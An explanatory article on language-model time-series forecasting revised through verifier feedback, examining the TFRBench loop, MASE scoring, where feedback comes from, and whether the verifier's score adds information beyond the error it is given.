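# Time-series forecasts by language models revised on a verifier's feedback

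## What a forecasting plan, a verifier and an error score are

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the hourly traffic on a road or the daily price of a share. Forecasting a time series means estimating its next values. Statistical models have done this for decades from the numbers alone, and neural networks came into use later. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have been applied to forecasting more recently. They are appealing because they can also take in news, holidays and company announcements, which may change the outlook before they affect the numbers.

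A language model can write a forecasting plan before it produces any numbers. The plan describes in words how trend, seasonality (a pattern that recurs every day, week or year) and outside events should shape the coming values. A second step turns the plan into a numerical forecast. A verifier, either another model or an ordinary program, then scores the plan and its forecast, and may add written advice on what to change. The language model revises the plan and the cycle repeats. Each pass is called a round. If the model writes several plans in one round, each plan with its forecast is called a candidate. In *TFRBench*, Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) at Google and the University of Kentucky built a loop of this kind to produce reference explanations for a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for forecasting systems.

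### The task and the language model's part in it

Every forecasting task has a history window, which is the past values the forecaster sees, and a horizon, which is the number of future steps to forecast. It also has one or more channels, which are series covering the same period. In the share-price tasks of Ahamed and colleagues, the history is 14 days, the horizon is 7 days and there are five channels. Their electricity tasks have a single channel, with 96 daily values as history and the next 96 as the horizon. Ninety-six days contain thirteen full weekly cycles but less than one year, so anything the forecaster knows about yearly patterns, such as the effect of winter, has to come from outside the window.

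The most direct way to forecast with a language model is to have it continue the numbers as if they were text. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes two early systems that did this. LLMTime gives the model only digits, separated by spaces so that the model processes each one as a separate unit, while PromptCast puts the numbers in a sentence and poses the forecast as a question. The approach needs only one call to the model, but its forecasts can be sensitive to changes in the input. One study in the survey found that small disturbances of the input made the forecasts much worse, while another found that added noise improved them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of how the systems encode numbers.

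A model that writes a plan first forecasts in two steps. In the notation of Ahamed and colleagues, it draws a plan $R$ from $P(R \mid X, E)$, where $X$ is the history and $E$ is a set of outside events, and then draws the forecast $Y$ from $P(Y \mid R, X)$. Because the second step does not include $E$, an event such as a holiday can affect the numbers only if the plan mentions it, which makes the plan worth reading. The extra step also adds a source of error, since a plan such as "decelerating growth" fits many sequences of numbers. When the forecast is bad, the final error is not enough to tell whether the plan was wrong or the translation into numbers was.

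A language model can also edit a forecast made by a specialist model, often a time-series foundation model such as TimesFM or Chronos. These models are pretrained on many numerical series and can forecast series they were not trained on, but they do not read text. The language model raises or lowers parts of the forecast, for instance because a factory has announced a shutdown. In *LLM Agents for Time-Series*, a survey of 47 papers, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) observe that the language-model systems that compete with the best methods on recent leaderboards do so by using strong time-series models, not by replacing them.

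There is good reason to keep the specialist's unedited forecast for comparison. Xu and colleagues report an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see which ones matter. Removing the language model from several forecasters left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. They acknowledge that the benchmarks may explain this result, because a purely numerical test contains no text for a language model to use. Even so, they find no established evidence that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised forecasting models. Any advantage would have to come from the information in the text or from revising the forecast.

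### Measuring the error

The simplest score for a forecast is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome at each step. MAE is in the units of the series, so it can't be compared across series of different scale. As *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, points out, an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units and poor for one that sells 30. A benchmark that includes both electricity and share prices therefore needs a score without units.

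Dividing a forecast's error by the error of a simple method removes the units. For seasonal data, the usual choice is the seasonal naive baseline, which repeats the last observed cycle. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that the forecast for next January is last January's value. This takes almost no computation and no understanding of the data, so a forecaster that cannot match it is of little use.

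Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, put the two ideas together as the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. They divided by the error of the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last value. The seasonal form, which Ahamed and colleagues use, looks back one full cycle instead:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{Q}, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H} |\hat{Y}_h - Y_h|}{H}, \qquad Q = \frac{\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |X_t - X_{t-m}|}{T-m}$$

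The numerator is the forecast's MAE over a horizon of $H$ steps, where $Y_h$ is the true value at step $h$ and $\hat{Y}_h$ is the forecast. The denominator $Q$ is the seasonal naive method's average error within the history, which has $T$ values, $X_1$ to $X_T$, and a cycle of $m$ steps.

For example, a kiosk might sell 10 crates of lemonade one winter, 20 the next summer, 12 the next winter and 24 the next summer. The cycle is two steps long, so the seasonal naive method would have missed by |12 − 10| = 2 and |24 − 20| = 4. Their mean, 3, is the denominator of the MASE. If a model forecasts 14 crates for the following winter and 26 for the following summer, and the kiosk then sells 12 and 25, the model's errors are 2 and 1. Its MAE is 1.5, and its MASE is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

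The seasonal naive forecast was more accurate than the model for these two seasons, even though the model's MASE of 0.5 looks like a comfortable win over that baseline. The naive forecast was 12 and 24, which is off by 0 and 1, so its MAE is 0.5, a third of the model's. The model's MASE was low because the kiosk's past was more erratic than the two seasons being forecast.

A forecast can also beat the seasonal naive forecast and still have a MASE above 1. Suppose a railway station opens next door and sales jump to 22 and 34. The seasonal naive forecast now misses by 10 in each season. A model that predicts part of the jump and forecasts 17 and 29 misses by only 5, half the naive error, yet its MASE is 5 / 3, or about 1.67. Hewamalage et al., in a guide to forecast evaluation, warn that after a structural break, meaning a lasting jump in the level or behaviour of a series, errors from the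 history may no longer represent the errors to come.

A MASE below 1 therefore means that the forecast's error was smaller than the naive method's typical error in the past, not necessarily that it beat the naive forecast on the same future window. MASE doesn't divide by the naive error on the future window because that window may be very short. Had the kiosk forecast only the winter, the naive error would have been zero and the ratio undefined. Hyndman and Koehler emphasized this problem and showed ordinary sales and share-return series on which the rival measures came out infinite or undefined. The history normally offers more values, and the denominator is zero only when every cycle in it is identical.

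A long horizon also makes a score of 1 harder to reach. The denominator is the seasonal naive method's error one cycle ahead. On a 96-day horizon with a weekly cycle, the same method would have to repeat its last week almost fourteen times, and if the series drifts, its error would grow with each repetition. Any forecaster faces the same drift. For the original version of the score, *Error measures* cites a 2011 forecasting study in which competitive methods reached a MASE of 1.38 on monthly data, 1.43 on quarterly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

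This matters when a loop uses a MASE of 1 as its stopping threshold, or when a benchmark combines many tasks, either by averaging their MASE values or by reporting a success rate, the share of forecasts with a MASE below 1. It has no effect when a verifier ranks candidates for the same task, because they share a denominator and MASE puts them in the same order as MAE.

Some forecasters give a probability distribution for each step instead of one number. The common score for these forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from scoringrules, defines the CRPS as the squared error of the forecast probability of exceeding a threshold, integrated over all thresholds.

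### Where the feedback comes from

A verifier must compare the forecast with something, and there are three possibilities. A grid operator, for example, might forecast the coming week's electricity demand on Sunday evening.

A week later, once the meters have recorded the true demand, anyone can compute the MASE. This is an outcome-based score, the most informative kind of feedback, but nobody has it on Sunday evening. Researchers working with old data do have it, because they can hide the last stretch of a series from the forecaster and show it to the verifier. Ahamed and colleagues do this. Their component that turns plans into numbers never sees the true future values, but the score used to decide whether another round is necessary is computed from them. This is legitimate for their purpose, which is to generate good explanations of series whose outcomes are already known, but the grid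 operator could not run such a loop.

On Sunday the operator does have a record of earlier weeks. Using only the data up to early March, the system can forecast the following week and compare the result with what happened to get a backtest score. The comparison has to respect the order of time, as Hewamalage et al. advise for series whose behaviour changes. Even then, the score can badly underestimate the coming error if a break with no precedent in the record lies ahead. Xu and colleagues caution that repeated search against one stretch of past data can select a method that suits only that stretch. They also warn that a language model may have seen the test's "future" during its own training, in which case its backtest results overstate its accuracy.

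The remaining possibility is a blind judgement, in which a person or a model rates the forecast using the history and the context, without knowing the outcome. The judge might notice that the plan mentions a public holiday on Thursday while the forecast values are those of an ordinary Thursday. Catching such contradictions is useful, but a forecast without them can still be wrong. Xu and colleagues state that, before the outcome is known, validation can reject malformed output and inconsistent reasoning but cannot verify the prediction itself.

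Only the backtest score and the blind judgement are available when someone makes a real forecast. A system may take its score from one source and its written advice from another, so each published result raises the question of what the verifier knew.

### How feedback loops came to forecasting

The loop was first used on text. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had the same language model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it using the criticism, without further training. Each rewrite drew on all earlier drafts and comments, and the cycle ran at most four times. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among the methods that improve answers by using more computation when the model responds.

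On many tasks the gains were large. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, went from a score of 15 to 45 on a task that asked for a sentence containing 20 to 30 given keywords. Most of the improvement came early. In code optimisation, the average score of three models rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first revision and only to 28.8 by the third. Specific criticism helped more than generic criticism. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

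Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 rising only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent on school-level problems and GPT-3.5 not improving at all. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback, since ChatGPT's comment on 94 per cent of the answers was that everything looked good. When the model received an outside signal of whether its current answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points. A calculation error within fluent reasoning is harder to spot than a missing keyword. A bad forecast is harder still to catch, because rereading it cannot show what will happen.

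Forecasting systems began using this pattern in 2025 and 2026. Chen and colleagues describe TimeSeriesScientist (2025), which runs statistical diagnostics and stores the results for later correction, and CastFlow (2026), which moves through planning, action, prediction and reflection. Other systems in their survey compare rival strategies and use each strategy's errors to choose between them. In *Beyond Model-Centric Prediction*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasting should stop being a single pass from past data to predicted values and become a process of perception, planning, action, reflection and memory, as it is for human experts.

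The position paper's case for reflection rests on the system judging the plausibility of its own forecasts "without external supervision". In 2023, this approach did almost nothing to improve models' mathematics. Models have since become far better at mathematics, and perhaps at finding their own mistakes. But the paper has no experiments, and it lists among the open problems that repeated reasoning can amplify uncertainty and pass errors along.

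## How a plan is written, turned into numbers, scored and revised

In the loop that Ahamed and colleagues built, the verifier receives the error of each forecast against the true values, so the loop does not rely on the model's own assessment of its work. They ran it on 9,819 forecasting tasks from the past and used the resulting explanations as references for grading other models' explanations.

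Most forecasting benchmarks check only the numbers, Ahamed and colleagues note in a summary for lay readers. Numbers are easy to check because the true values are on record. Explanations have no such record, so the team generated reference explanations, according to their conference slides. In the TFRBench test, a model forecasts a series and explains its forecast. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, then compares the explanation with the reference and scores it from 1 to 5 on four points: its knowledge of the field, its account of trend and seasonality, its use of events, and whether the forecast numbers follow from the explanation.

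The tested model works from the history alone, while the loop that writes the references also looks up events in the forecast period. Ahamed and colleagues defend this by arguing that a reference written without the earnings reports and holidays would have to treat their effects as noise. It makes the comparison harder for the tested model. One model was given Amazon's share prices up to 16 March 1998 and predicted a quiet week. The judge gave it 2 out of 5 for events because it had missed China's announcement of economic reforms on 19 March and President Clinton's claim of executive privilege on 20 March, which nobody could have read about on 16 March.

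### Finding events and checking assumptions

Ahamed and colleagues divide the work among five agents, for search, reasoning, forecasting, verification and summary. Each agent is a language model with a fixed instruction, or prompt, for one job. All five use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The search agent starts from the name of the dataset, a hint about the location, and the dates of the history and the horizon. It searches Google for holidays, storms, sporting events and economic announcements in both periods, and returns a short dated list with no comment on their effects. For an Apple share-price task from autumn 1983, it ran five searches, such as "major events in USA November 1983", none of which mentioned Apple. It listed the signing of the bill for Martin Luther King Day, Jesse Jackson's entry into the presidential race, a bombing at the US Senate, Veterans Day and a blizzard.

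An audit of the finished references found 25,701 mentions of events. All but 83 were of events that began before the end of the horizon, and most of the exceptions were predictable dates such as Christmas. But an event inside the horizon can also reveal the outcome. Although the agents never receive the true future values as data, a search engine can return news reports about them. The plan for Amazon shares in July 2010 had the price opening near $5.30 on the 23rd, after a close of $6.00, in reaction to the company's quarterly results. Nothing in the earlier prices would suggest that figure, so it probably came from reports of the fall or from the model's memory of them.

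Ahamed and colleagues gave the tested models knowledge of future events on 100 tasks. This evidently helped very little, as the average MASE fell only from 1.78 to 1.76. The test did not measure how much a plan gains when it also contains the size of the market's reaction.

Once it has the events, the reasoning agent drafts a plan and lists its assumptions about each channel. Under a separate prompt, the model then searches the web for evidence on every assumption and labels it right, wrong or unverifiable. Of the 16 assumptions in the Apple draft, it labeled 13 right and three unverifiable. Most of the 13 were general truths, for instance that market sentiment moves share prices and that trading slows around holidays. The forecast depended far more on the three unverifiable ones: that the price would steady after its sharp drop, that the weekly pattern would persist, and that volatility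 would ease.

The reasoning agent then rewrites the draft as a final plan, correcting whatever the check labelled wrong. Its prompt contains no rule for unverifiable assumptions, and in the Apple task the final plans kept both the steadying price and the weekly pattern. The prompt also forbids mentioning corrections or listing assumptions, so a reader of the finished explanation cannot tell which claims had evidence behind them and which were guesses.

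The agent writes several final plans in parallel from the same draft, five in the Apple task. The plans differ because Ahamed and colleagues set the agent's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.7. They set it to 0 for the forecasting agent and the verifier, so both always choose the most likely next word.

### A plan for solar power

A plan follows a standard decomposition of a series into trend, seasonality and residuals (whatever is left over). For each channel, the agent writes one paragraph on each component, with events covered under residuals, and another on how the channel relates to other channels. Ahamed and colleagues report that plans for share prices run to 1,600–1,800 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), against 400–600 for solar power, electricity and road traffic. They attribute the difference to a higher "cognitive load",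 but the number of channels may fully explain it, since the share-price tasks have five channels and the others have one.

One published example is a plan for forecasting the output of a simulated solar plant in Alabama in spring 2006. *Solar Power Data for Integration Studies*, a dataset from NLR (formerly the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory), contains the output of about 6,000 such plants under the actual weather of 2006. Researchers at Monash University prepared a subset with 137 series for Alabama, *Solar Dataset (10 Minutes Observations)* (2020). TFRBench uses daily values, with 96 days of history and 96 days to forecast.

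The plan has output rising smoothly as the days lengthen, at the same rate as from February to March. It adds a 7-day cycle with the same shape and size as in the history. The residuals should stay "highly volatile" because of passing clouds. For the one large event, a tornado outbreak on 7 and 8 April, the plan cuts output to 10 to 30 per cent of its normal level, with a moderate reduction on the 6th and a smaller one on the 9th. It makes no adjustment for Memorial Day, Independence Day or two local occasions, because social events do not affect sunshine.

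That last point is correct, and it also counts against the 7-day cycle. Cloud cover has no weekly cycle, and a simulated plant has no weekly staffing schedule. A decomposition with its period set to seven days will produce a seven-day pattern from any series, including pure noise. The cycle in the plan is therefore probably a by-product of the method rather than a property of solar power.

The tornado adjustment is plausible for 7 April but unsupported for the 8th. The outbreak was real and reached Alabama, where tornadoes touched down between about 6 p.m. on the 7th and 3 a.m. on the 8th, local time. Storm clouds may well have arrived earlier and darkened the afternoon of the 7th. The adjustment for the 8th assumes that the clouds stayed through that day, but the plan gives no reason to expect this. The score is a poor check on the adjustment because it averages the error over 96 days, and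 these two have little effect on it.

### What the plan leaves to the forecasting agent

Ahamed and colleagues' prompts require plans to be written in words, without equations or sample calculations, although the final plan must include some approximate figures, such as an upward shift of roughly 10 to 15 units. The forecasting agent has to turn the final plan into one exact number for every step.

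For the solar plant that means 96 numbers, and the plan does not determine most of them. If normal output in early April were 10 megawatts, any value from 1 to 3 would satisfy the plan for the 7th. A "moderate" reduction on the 6th could mean 8 megawatts or 6. The trend is a bigger problem, because the plan tells the agent to continue the February-to-March rate of increase through the whole horizon, which runs into July. Days lengthen fastest around the March equinox and stop lengthening at the June solstice, so a forecast that follows the plan is likely to end up too high.

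The volatile residuals pose a similar problem. The agent can leave out the day-to-day swings or invent some, but invented swings will almost certainly fall on the wrong days and usually make the forecast less accurate. Suppose output is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12 megawatts each day. A flat forecast of 10 is off by 1.33 megawatts on average. A forecast that jumps at random among the same three values looks much more like the real series but is off by 1.78 megawatts on average.

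The Apple task suggests how much can depend on turning the plan into numbers. All five final plans had the share price levelling off and the trading volume falling back from a recent peak, with a temporary surge around the Senate bombing. Their forecasts had MASE values of 0.106, 0.250, 0.776, 1.807 and 1.859. The verifier's comments on the two worst described the plans as detailed and logical but criticized the forecasts for contradicting them with huge new spikes in volume. The plans did differ in their details, so the translation into numbers may not account for the whole gap.

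### Scoring, stopping and trying again

For each candidate, the verifier receives the plan, the forecast, the history and the MASE, and returns a score from 1 to 5 with a short comment. The score is meant to reflect both the error and how well the plan and the numbers fit together. The loop keeps the best candidate of the round. In the Apple task, three candidates scored 5, and the loop kept the one with the lowest MASE.

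The loop stops when the best candidate has a MASE below 1 and a score of at least 4. Ahamed and colleagues describe a MASE below 1 as outperforming the naive baseline, but the kiosk example showed that it does not guarantee this. If the candidate fails either condition, a new round begins. After three rounds without success, the task gets no reference explanation and drops out of the benchmark. Ahamed and colleagues chose three rounds to balance the share of tasks that succeed against the cost of more rounds.

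Between rounds, a diagnostic prompt turns the failure into a single instruction. The model receives the MASE, the verifier's score and comment, the failed plan and forecast, and the history. It has to work through them in order:

1. It reads the verifier's score. A 1 or a 2 suggests that the plan itself was at fault.
2. It checks whether the forecast followed the plan.
3. It checks whether the plan made sense given the history.
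4. It writes one specific recommendation for the next attempt, for example to re-examine the effect of a heatwave and try a more moderate adjustment.

The prompt forbids the model to ask for the true values. The only information the model receives about the outcome is the MASE, a single number for the whole horizon that does not show whether the forecast was too high or too low, or on which days. An instruction to make the heatwave adjustment more moderate is therefore an informed guess. The prompt also opens with the statement that the MASE was 1 or more, which is false for a candidate that failed only on its score. Such a candidate needs quite different advice.

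In the pseudocode that Ahamed and colleagues published, the feedback goes to the step that drafts the plan and its assumptions, not to the later step that writes the final plans. The prompts are consistent with this, since the one for the draft has a slot for feedback from the previous round, while the one for the final plans has slots only for the data, the events, the draft and the results of the fact check. A recommendation can therefore change the final plans only by changing the draft. One advantage is that any new assumption it leads to goes through the web search like the others.

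The verifier's advice goes to the agent that drafts the plan, which is a drawback when the plan was fine and the forecast ignored it, as the verifier found with the two worst Apple candidates. For this case, the diagnostic prompt suggests advice to try again, "following the reasoning more literally", which only the forecasting agent could act on. The drafting agent can at most describe the same plan more concretely, and its prompt bars it from simple linear projections. A second round may still succeed, but it also brings new plans, any of which might have done better without advice. Separating the effect of the advice from the effect of drawing new plans requires a comparison with resampling.

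Once a plan has passed, the summary agent condenses it, and a smaller loop tests the summary by having the forecasting agent work from it without the full plan. If the forecast's MASE is 1 or above, another prompt asks the model to suggest what the summary lost, such as a numerical range or the effect of an event, and the summary agent tries again. Like the main loop, this one needs the true future values, so the grid operator could not run it for the coming week.

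### Scale, cost and what the loop threw away

The tasks come from ten datasets in five domains. Car parts are the only monthly series, and the share prices have the shortest windows. The figures below come from Ahamed and colleagues, and the percentages of tasks are calculated from their counts.

| Dataset | Domain | History and horizon | Tasks | Tasks with a reference | Candidates discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
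| Solar power | Energy | 96 + 96 days | 274 | 193 (70%) | 86.8% |
| Electricity | Energy | 96 + 96 days | 1,346 | 353 (26%) | 95.0% |
| Car parts | Sales | 25 + 25 months | 1,037 | 692 (67%) | 63.6% |
| Pasta sales | Sales | 96 + 96 days | 1,370 | 1,076 (79%) | 61.3% |
| Cloud storage | Web and cloud | 96 + 96 hours | 1,153 | 678 (59%) | 81.0% |
| Wikipedia visits | Web and cloud | 96 + 96 days | 1,214 | 710 (58%) | 80.1% |
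| Road traffic | Transport | 96 + 96 hours | 1,104 | 449 (41%) | 93.3% |
| New York taxis | Transport | 96 + 96 hours | 1,000 | 391 (39%) | 95.0% |
| Amazon shares | Finance | 14 + 7 days | 512 | 328 (64%) | 84.5% |
| Apple shares | Finance | 14 + 7 days | 809 | 509 (63%) | 86.2% |

The loop produced 103,660 candidates and discarded 86,951 of them (83.9 per cent) because their MASE was 1 or more or their score was below 4. About 55 per cent of tasks (5,379) ended up with a reference. This share is higher than the share of candidates kept because a task needs only one good candidate and the hard tasks produce the most candidates. If every round had five candidates, as in the Apple example, a task that succeeded in the first round would contribute five and a task that never succeeded would contribute fifteen. On that assumption, electricity tasks took 2.6 rounds on average and pasta sales tasks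 took 1.6.

The high discard rate does not prove, as Ahamed and colleagues claim it does, that the verifier filters out bad numbers and invented causal stories, because the rate combines two conditions, one on the MASE and one on the verifier's score. A program that computed the MASE and ignored the text would have discarded many of the same candidates, and the paper does not report how many the verifier rejected on its score alone.

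Each task cost about $4.53 on average, for roughly 100,000 input tokens, 2,500 output tokens and five searches. If that average holds for all 9,819 tasks, the whole run cost about $44,500. The output figure seems low and may not include every call, because five solar plans of 500 tokens each would account for all of it, leaving nothing for drafts, forecasts or comments. Testing a new model against the finished references costs only about $45 for the full set, because each task needs just one call for the forecast with its explanation and one for the judge.

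Ahamed and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro to save money. On 100 electricity tasks, it reached a MASE below 1 in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for the newer and more expensive Gemini 3 Pro. They also regenerated references with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for one dataset in each domain. Whether a task succeeded was the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 83 to 96 per cent of cases. Whether a task has a reference thus seems to depend more on the series than on the model that wrote the plans. The benchmark leaves out many of the series that are hardest to forecast, including almost three quarters of the electricity tasks.

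## What the verifier's score measures when it has been told the error

A candidate can supply a reference explanation only if its MASE is low enough and its score from the verifier is high enough. The score is meant to catch problems that an average error can miss, such as a plan that makes no sense or a forecast that doesn't follow its plan. This works only if the score provides information that the MASE doesn't, but the verifier is given the MASE before it scores the candidate.

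### Error ranges in the scoring instructions

The verifier's prompt contains the sentence "You do not have the ground truth." This is true only in that the verifier never receives the true future values. The first input listed in the prompt is the forecast's MASE, which can only be computed from those values. The prompt labels a MASE below 1 as good and a MASE of 1 or more as bad, then describes each score in terms of the plan, the forecast and the MASE.

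| Score | Plan and forecast | Example of a matching MASE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specific, well-verified plan; forecast clearly matches it | Below 0.5 |
| 4 | Good plan; forecast generally follows it | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 3 | Generic plan or forecast, or an imperfect match | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | Vague plan; forecast does not match it | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| 1 | Illogical plan; nonsensical forecast | Above 2.0 |

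Only the MASE ranges in these instructions are precise. Two readers could disagree about whether a plan is "specific" or merely "good", but not about whether 0.8 lies between 0.5 and 1.0. The prompt also has no rule for conflicts, such as an excellent plan that leads to a MASE of 1.8.

The ranges are also the same for every task, however erratic its history, so a verifier that followed them would give a 4 even to the kiosk forecast, which was less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast.

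Ahamed and colleagues grouped the candidates by score and found that those with higher scores had lower MASE values. They conclude that the score is well calibrated and "a reliable proxy for forecast quality during inference", that is, when the system is in use. But a verifier could produce this pattern without reading the plans. Given forecasts with MASE values of 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.5, it could take the scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the ranges, and these would match the errors perfectly. A verifier that gave the plans more weight would probably show a weaker link between score and MASE, since some well-written plans lead to bad forecasts.

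Some of the link may be genuine, because forecasts that contradict their plans may be less accurate on average, and a careful reader could notice the contradiction without knowing the MASE. One could test this by deleting the MASE and its ranges from the prompt, scoring the same candidates again and comparing the new scores with the errors. Ahamed and colleagues report no such test, so their result can't show that the score would work for a real forecast. The grid operator would have to leave the MASE out of the prompt, and the verifier's reliability without it is unknown.

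The score depends on more than the MASE. In two published cases, the verifier gave a 2 to candidates with MASE values of 0.81 and 0.88 because their forecasts contradicted their plans. The published distribution of the best MASE per task gives a rough idea of how often the score made a difference. For a quarter of the solar power tasks, even the best candidate had a MASE of about 1.03 or more, so at most 75 per cent could pass on the MASE. Since 70 per cent received a reference, the score can have kept no more than about 5 per cent from receiving one. The score seems to have mattered more for car parts. Three quarters of those tasks had a candidate with a MASE of 0.96 or less, but only 67 per cent received a reference. The score would have kept at least 8 per cent from receiving one, unless the distribution leaves out tasks for which the MASE is undefined.

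### Five plans for Apple shares

The five nearly identical plans for the Apple task of November 1983 show how closely the score can follow the MASE. Each plan has the bombing at the US Senate on 7 November briefly lowering the price and raising the trading volume, but the plans differ on the size of the jump in volume.

| Candidate | Jump in volume in the plan | MASE | Verifier's score | Score suggested by the MASE alone |
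|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To 1.5–2.5 times the recent average | 0.106 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | "Large", without a figure | 1.859 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | To 30–50% above the falling trend | 1.807 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | To 50–100% above the trend | 0.250 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | To 50–100% above the recent trend | 0.776 | 5 | 4 |

The MASE ranges alone would have given four of the five scores exactly and missed candidate 5's score by one point. The verifier called that candidate's MASE "excellent", although its instructions use that word for values below 0.5.

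The verifier's comments on the plans of candidates 1 and 2 are similarly positive. They describe the first plan as "exceptionally detailed and coherent" and the second as detailed and logical, although the verifier's instructions reserve a score of 2 for vague reasoning. The comments differ only on the forecasts. According to the verifier, the first forecast followed its plan perfectly, while the second contradicted its plan by predicting a record spike in volume.

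A model revising candidate 2 could usefully learn from this comment that the forecast volume should stay below the recent peak, which anyone could check against the history without knowing the outcome. But the comment does not identify anything to change in the plan, or show how large the jump in volume should be or whether there should be one. Comparing the other plans doesn't answer these questions either. Candidate 1's plan allowed the largest jump of those that gave a figure, and its forecast had the lowest error. Candidate 3's plan had the smallest, yet the verifier criticised its forecast for "massive volume spikes". No model had to revise anything, because three candidates passed in the first round.

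The verifier may also have criticised the forecast because it was given a large error. With a MASE of 0.2, it might have praised the same spike in volume as a well-judged response to the bombing. An easy test would be to give it candidate 2 again with a false MASE of 0.2. If the score rose to 5 and the criticism disappeared, the original comment would have been a rationalisation of the reported error. If the verifier still criticised the spike, it would have found a real contradiction.

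Meanwhile, it overlooked a mistake that all five plans share. The bomb exploded at 10:58 p.m. on 7 November, hours after the stock market had closed, so it could not have affected trading that day. Yet every plan places part of the fall in price or the jump in volume on the 7th. The plans also contradict themselves, because they all have the next morning's opening price fall in response to the overnight news. Candidate 2 also calls Veterans Day a market holiday but forecasts lighter trading for that day, when a closed market would have no trading.

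Correcting these mistakes would have improved the plans, whatever the effect on the MASE. The verifier mentioned neither mistake, and it praised candidate 4 for correctly identifying the impact of the bombing. On their project website, Ahamed and colleagues use candidate 1's plan, including the fall in price on the 7th, as the example of the benchmark's reasoning. A score of 5 therefore does not guarantee that a plan's causal story is possible, let alone true.

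### Planted faults, human experts and a second model

Ahamed and colleagues ran three tests to show that the score also reflects the quality of the reasoning. In the first, they planted faults in 50 reference explanations, such as made-up events or context from a different domain. The average score fell from 4.22 to 1.34, and the verifier rejected 47 of the 50 altered explanations.

How much this test proves depends on which MASE the verifier was given with the altered explanations. If it was given the original forecast and its good MASE, the test is strong evidence that its score depends on the text and that serious faults there can outweigh a low error. If the forecasting agent made a new forecast from each altered explanation, the errors probably rose too, and that alone would have lowered the scores. Ahamed and colleagues do not specify which they did.

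In either case, the planted faults were probably easier to find than those in ordinary plans. An explanation of electricity demand that discusses share prices is obviously wrong. A fabricated event is harder to recognise because the verifier's prompt provides neither a search tool nor the search agent's list of events, so the verifier has to rely on the model's training or on how plausible the event seems. The mistake about the Senate bombing is harder still to catch, because the event is real, the date is correct and the supposed effect sounds reasonable. Catching it requires information about the time of the explosion.

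For the second test, three experts rated 20 samples without seeing the verifier's score or the MASE. They ranged from PhD students close to graduating to a staff research scientist. Their combined rating had a correlation of 0.704 with the verifier's score, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. With only 20 samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.87 by a standard approximation, so the agreement could be modest or very strong.

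The experts' ratings on separate criteria are more informative:

| Criterion | Reference samples | Discarded samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the domain | 4.26 | 3.67 | 0.59 |
| Correctness of the forecast | 3.88 | 2.72 | 1.16 |
| Relevance of events | 4.17 | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| Consistency of text and numbers | 4.07 | 3.78 | 0.29 |

The experts preferred the reference samples on every criterion, which supports the filter as a whole. But the largest difference was in the correctness of the forecast, which the MASE already measures, and the smallest was in the consistency between text and numbers, which the verifier's score was supposed to measure. On the three other criteria, the experts rated even the discarded samples between 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5, so most of them had respectable explanations but worse forecasts.

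The experts may have seen the actual outcomes even though the MASE was hidden from them. They used the same four criteria as the benchmark's judge, whose prompt includes the actual future values and describes the task as part of a "Human Eval process". If the experts worked from the same material, they could see how far off each forecast was.

In the third test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 100 summaries of plans, half of which had led to a forecast with a MASE below 1. The successful summaries averaged 4.36, and 98 per cent scored 4 or more. The failed ones averaged 1.62, and none scored above 2. The scores therefore classify at least 99 of the 100 summaries correctly. Ahamed and colleagues take this as independent confirmation that the reference explanations are well grounded.

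The paper describes Claude as working "blindly" but does not list what Claude was shown. The word could mean that Claude did not know the MASE, or only that it did not know the verifier's score. The one published verifier prompt includes the MASE. If Claude used that prompt, it could have separated the two groups by checking whether the MASE was below 1.

If Claude really had only the summaries and the histories, the result would be remarkable, because it would mean that a model can tell almost without error from a description of a forecast whether the forecast will prove accurate. Claude was far from that good at forecasting. Its average MASE was 1.57 on electricity and 1.84 on New York taxis when it explained its forecasts first. The human experts also saw a much smaller gap between reference and discarded samples, giving them average scores of 4.10 and 3.42 over the four criteria, although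 their scale and samples were different.

No failed summary received a 3, the score that failures with a MASE between 1.0 and 1.5 should have received if Claude simply read its scores off the MASE ranges. This suggests that it did not, but Ahamed and colleagues do not give the MASE values of the 50 failures, which may all have been above 1.5. Until they publish Claude's inputs, the test can't count as evidence that a judge who had not been told the outcome would agree with the verifier.

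### The benchmark's judge sees the future values

The judge that grades other models on the finished benchmark has even more information about the outcome than the verifier does, because it receives the actual future values. This is reasonable for grading past forecasts, but it affects what one can conclude from the judge's scores.

The judge gave the forecast for Amazon shares in March 1998 a 5 for domain knowledge and a 5 for consistency, because the terms were right for the field and the numbers matched the text. It gave a 2 for events and a 2 for the account of trend and seasonality, objecting to the latter because the price had risen to $0.35 instead of dipping to $0.32. Nobody could have made that objection before the outcome was known. The average of the four scores, 3.5, therefore reflects both the quality of the explanation and how the future turned out.

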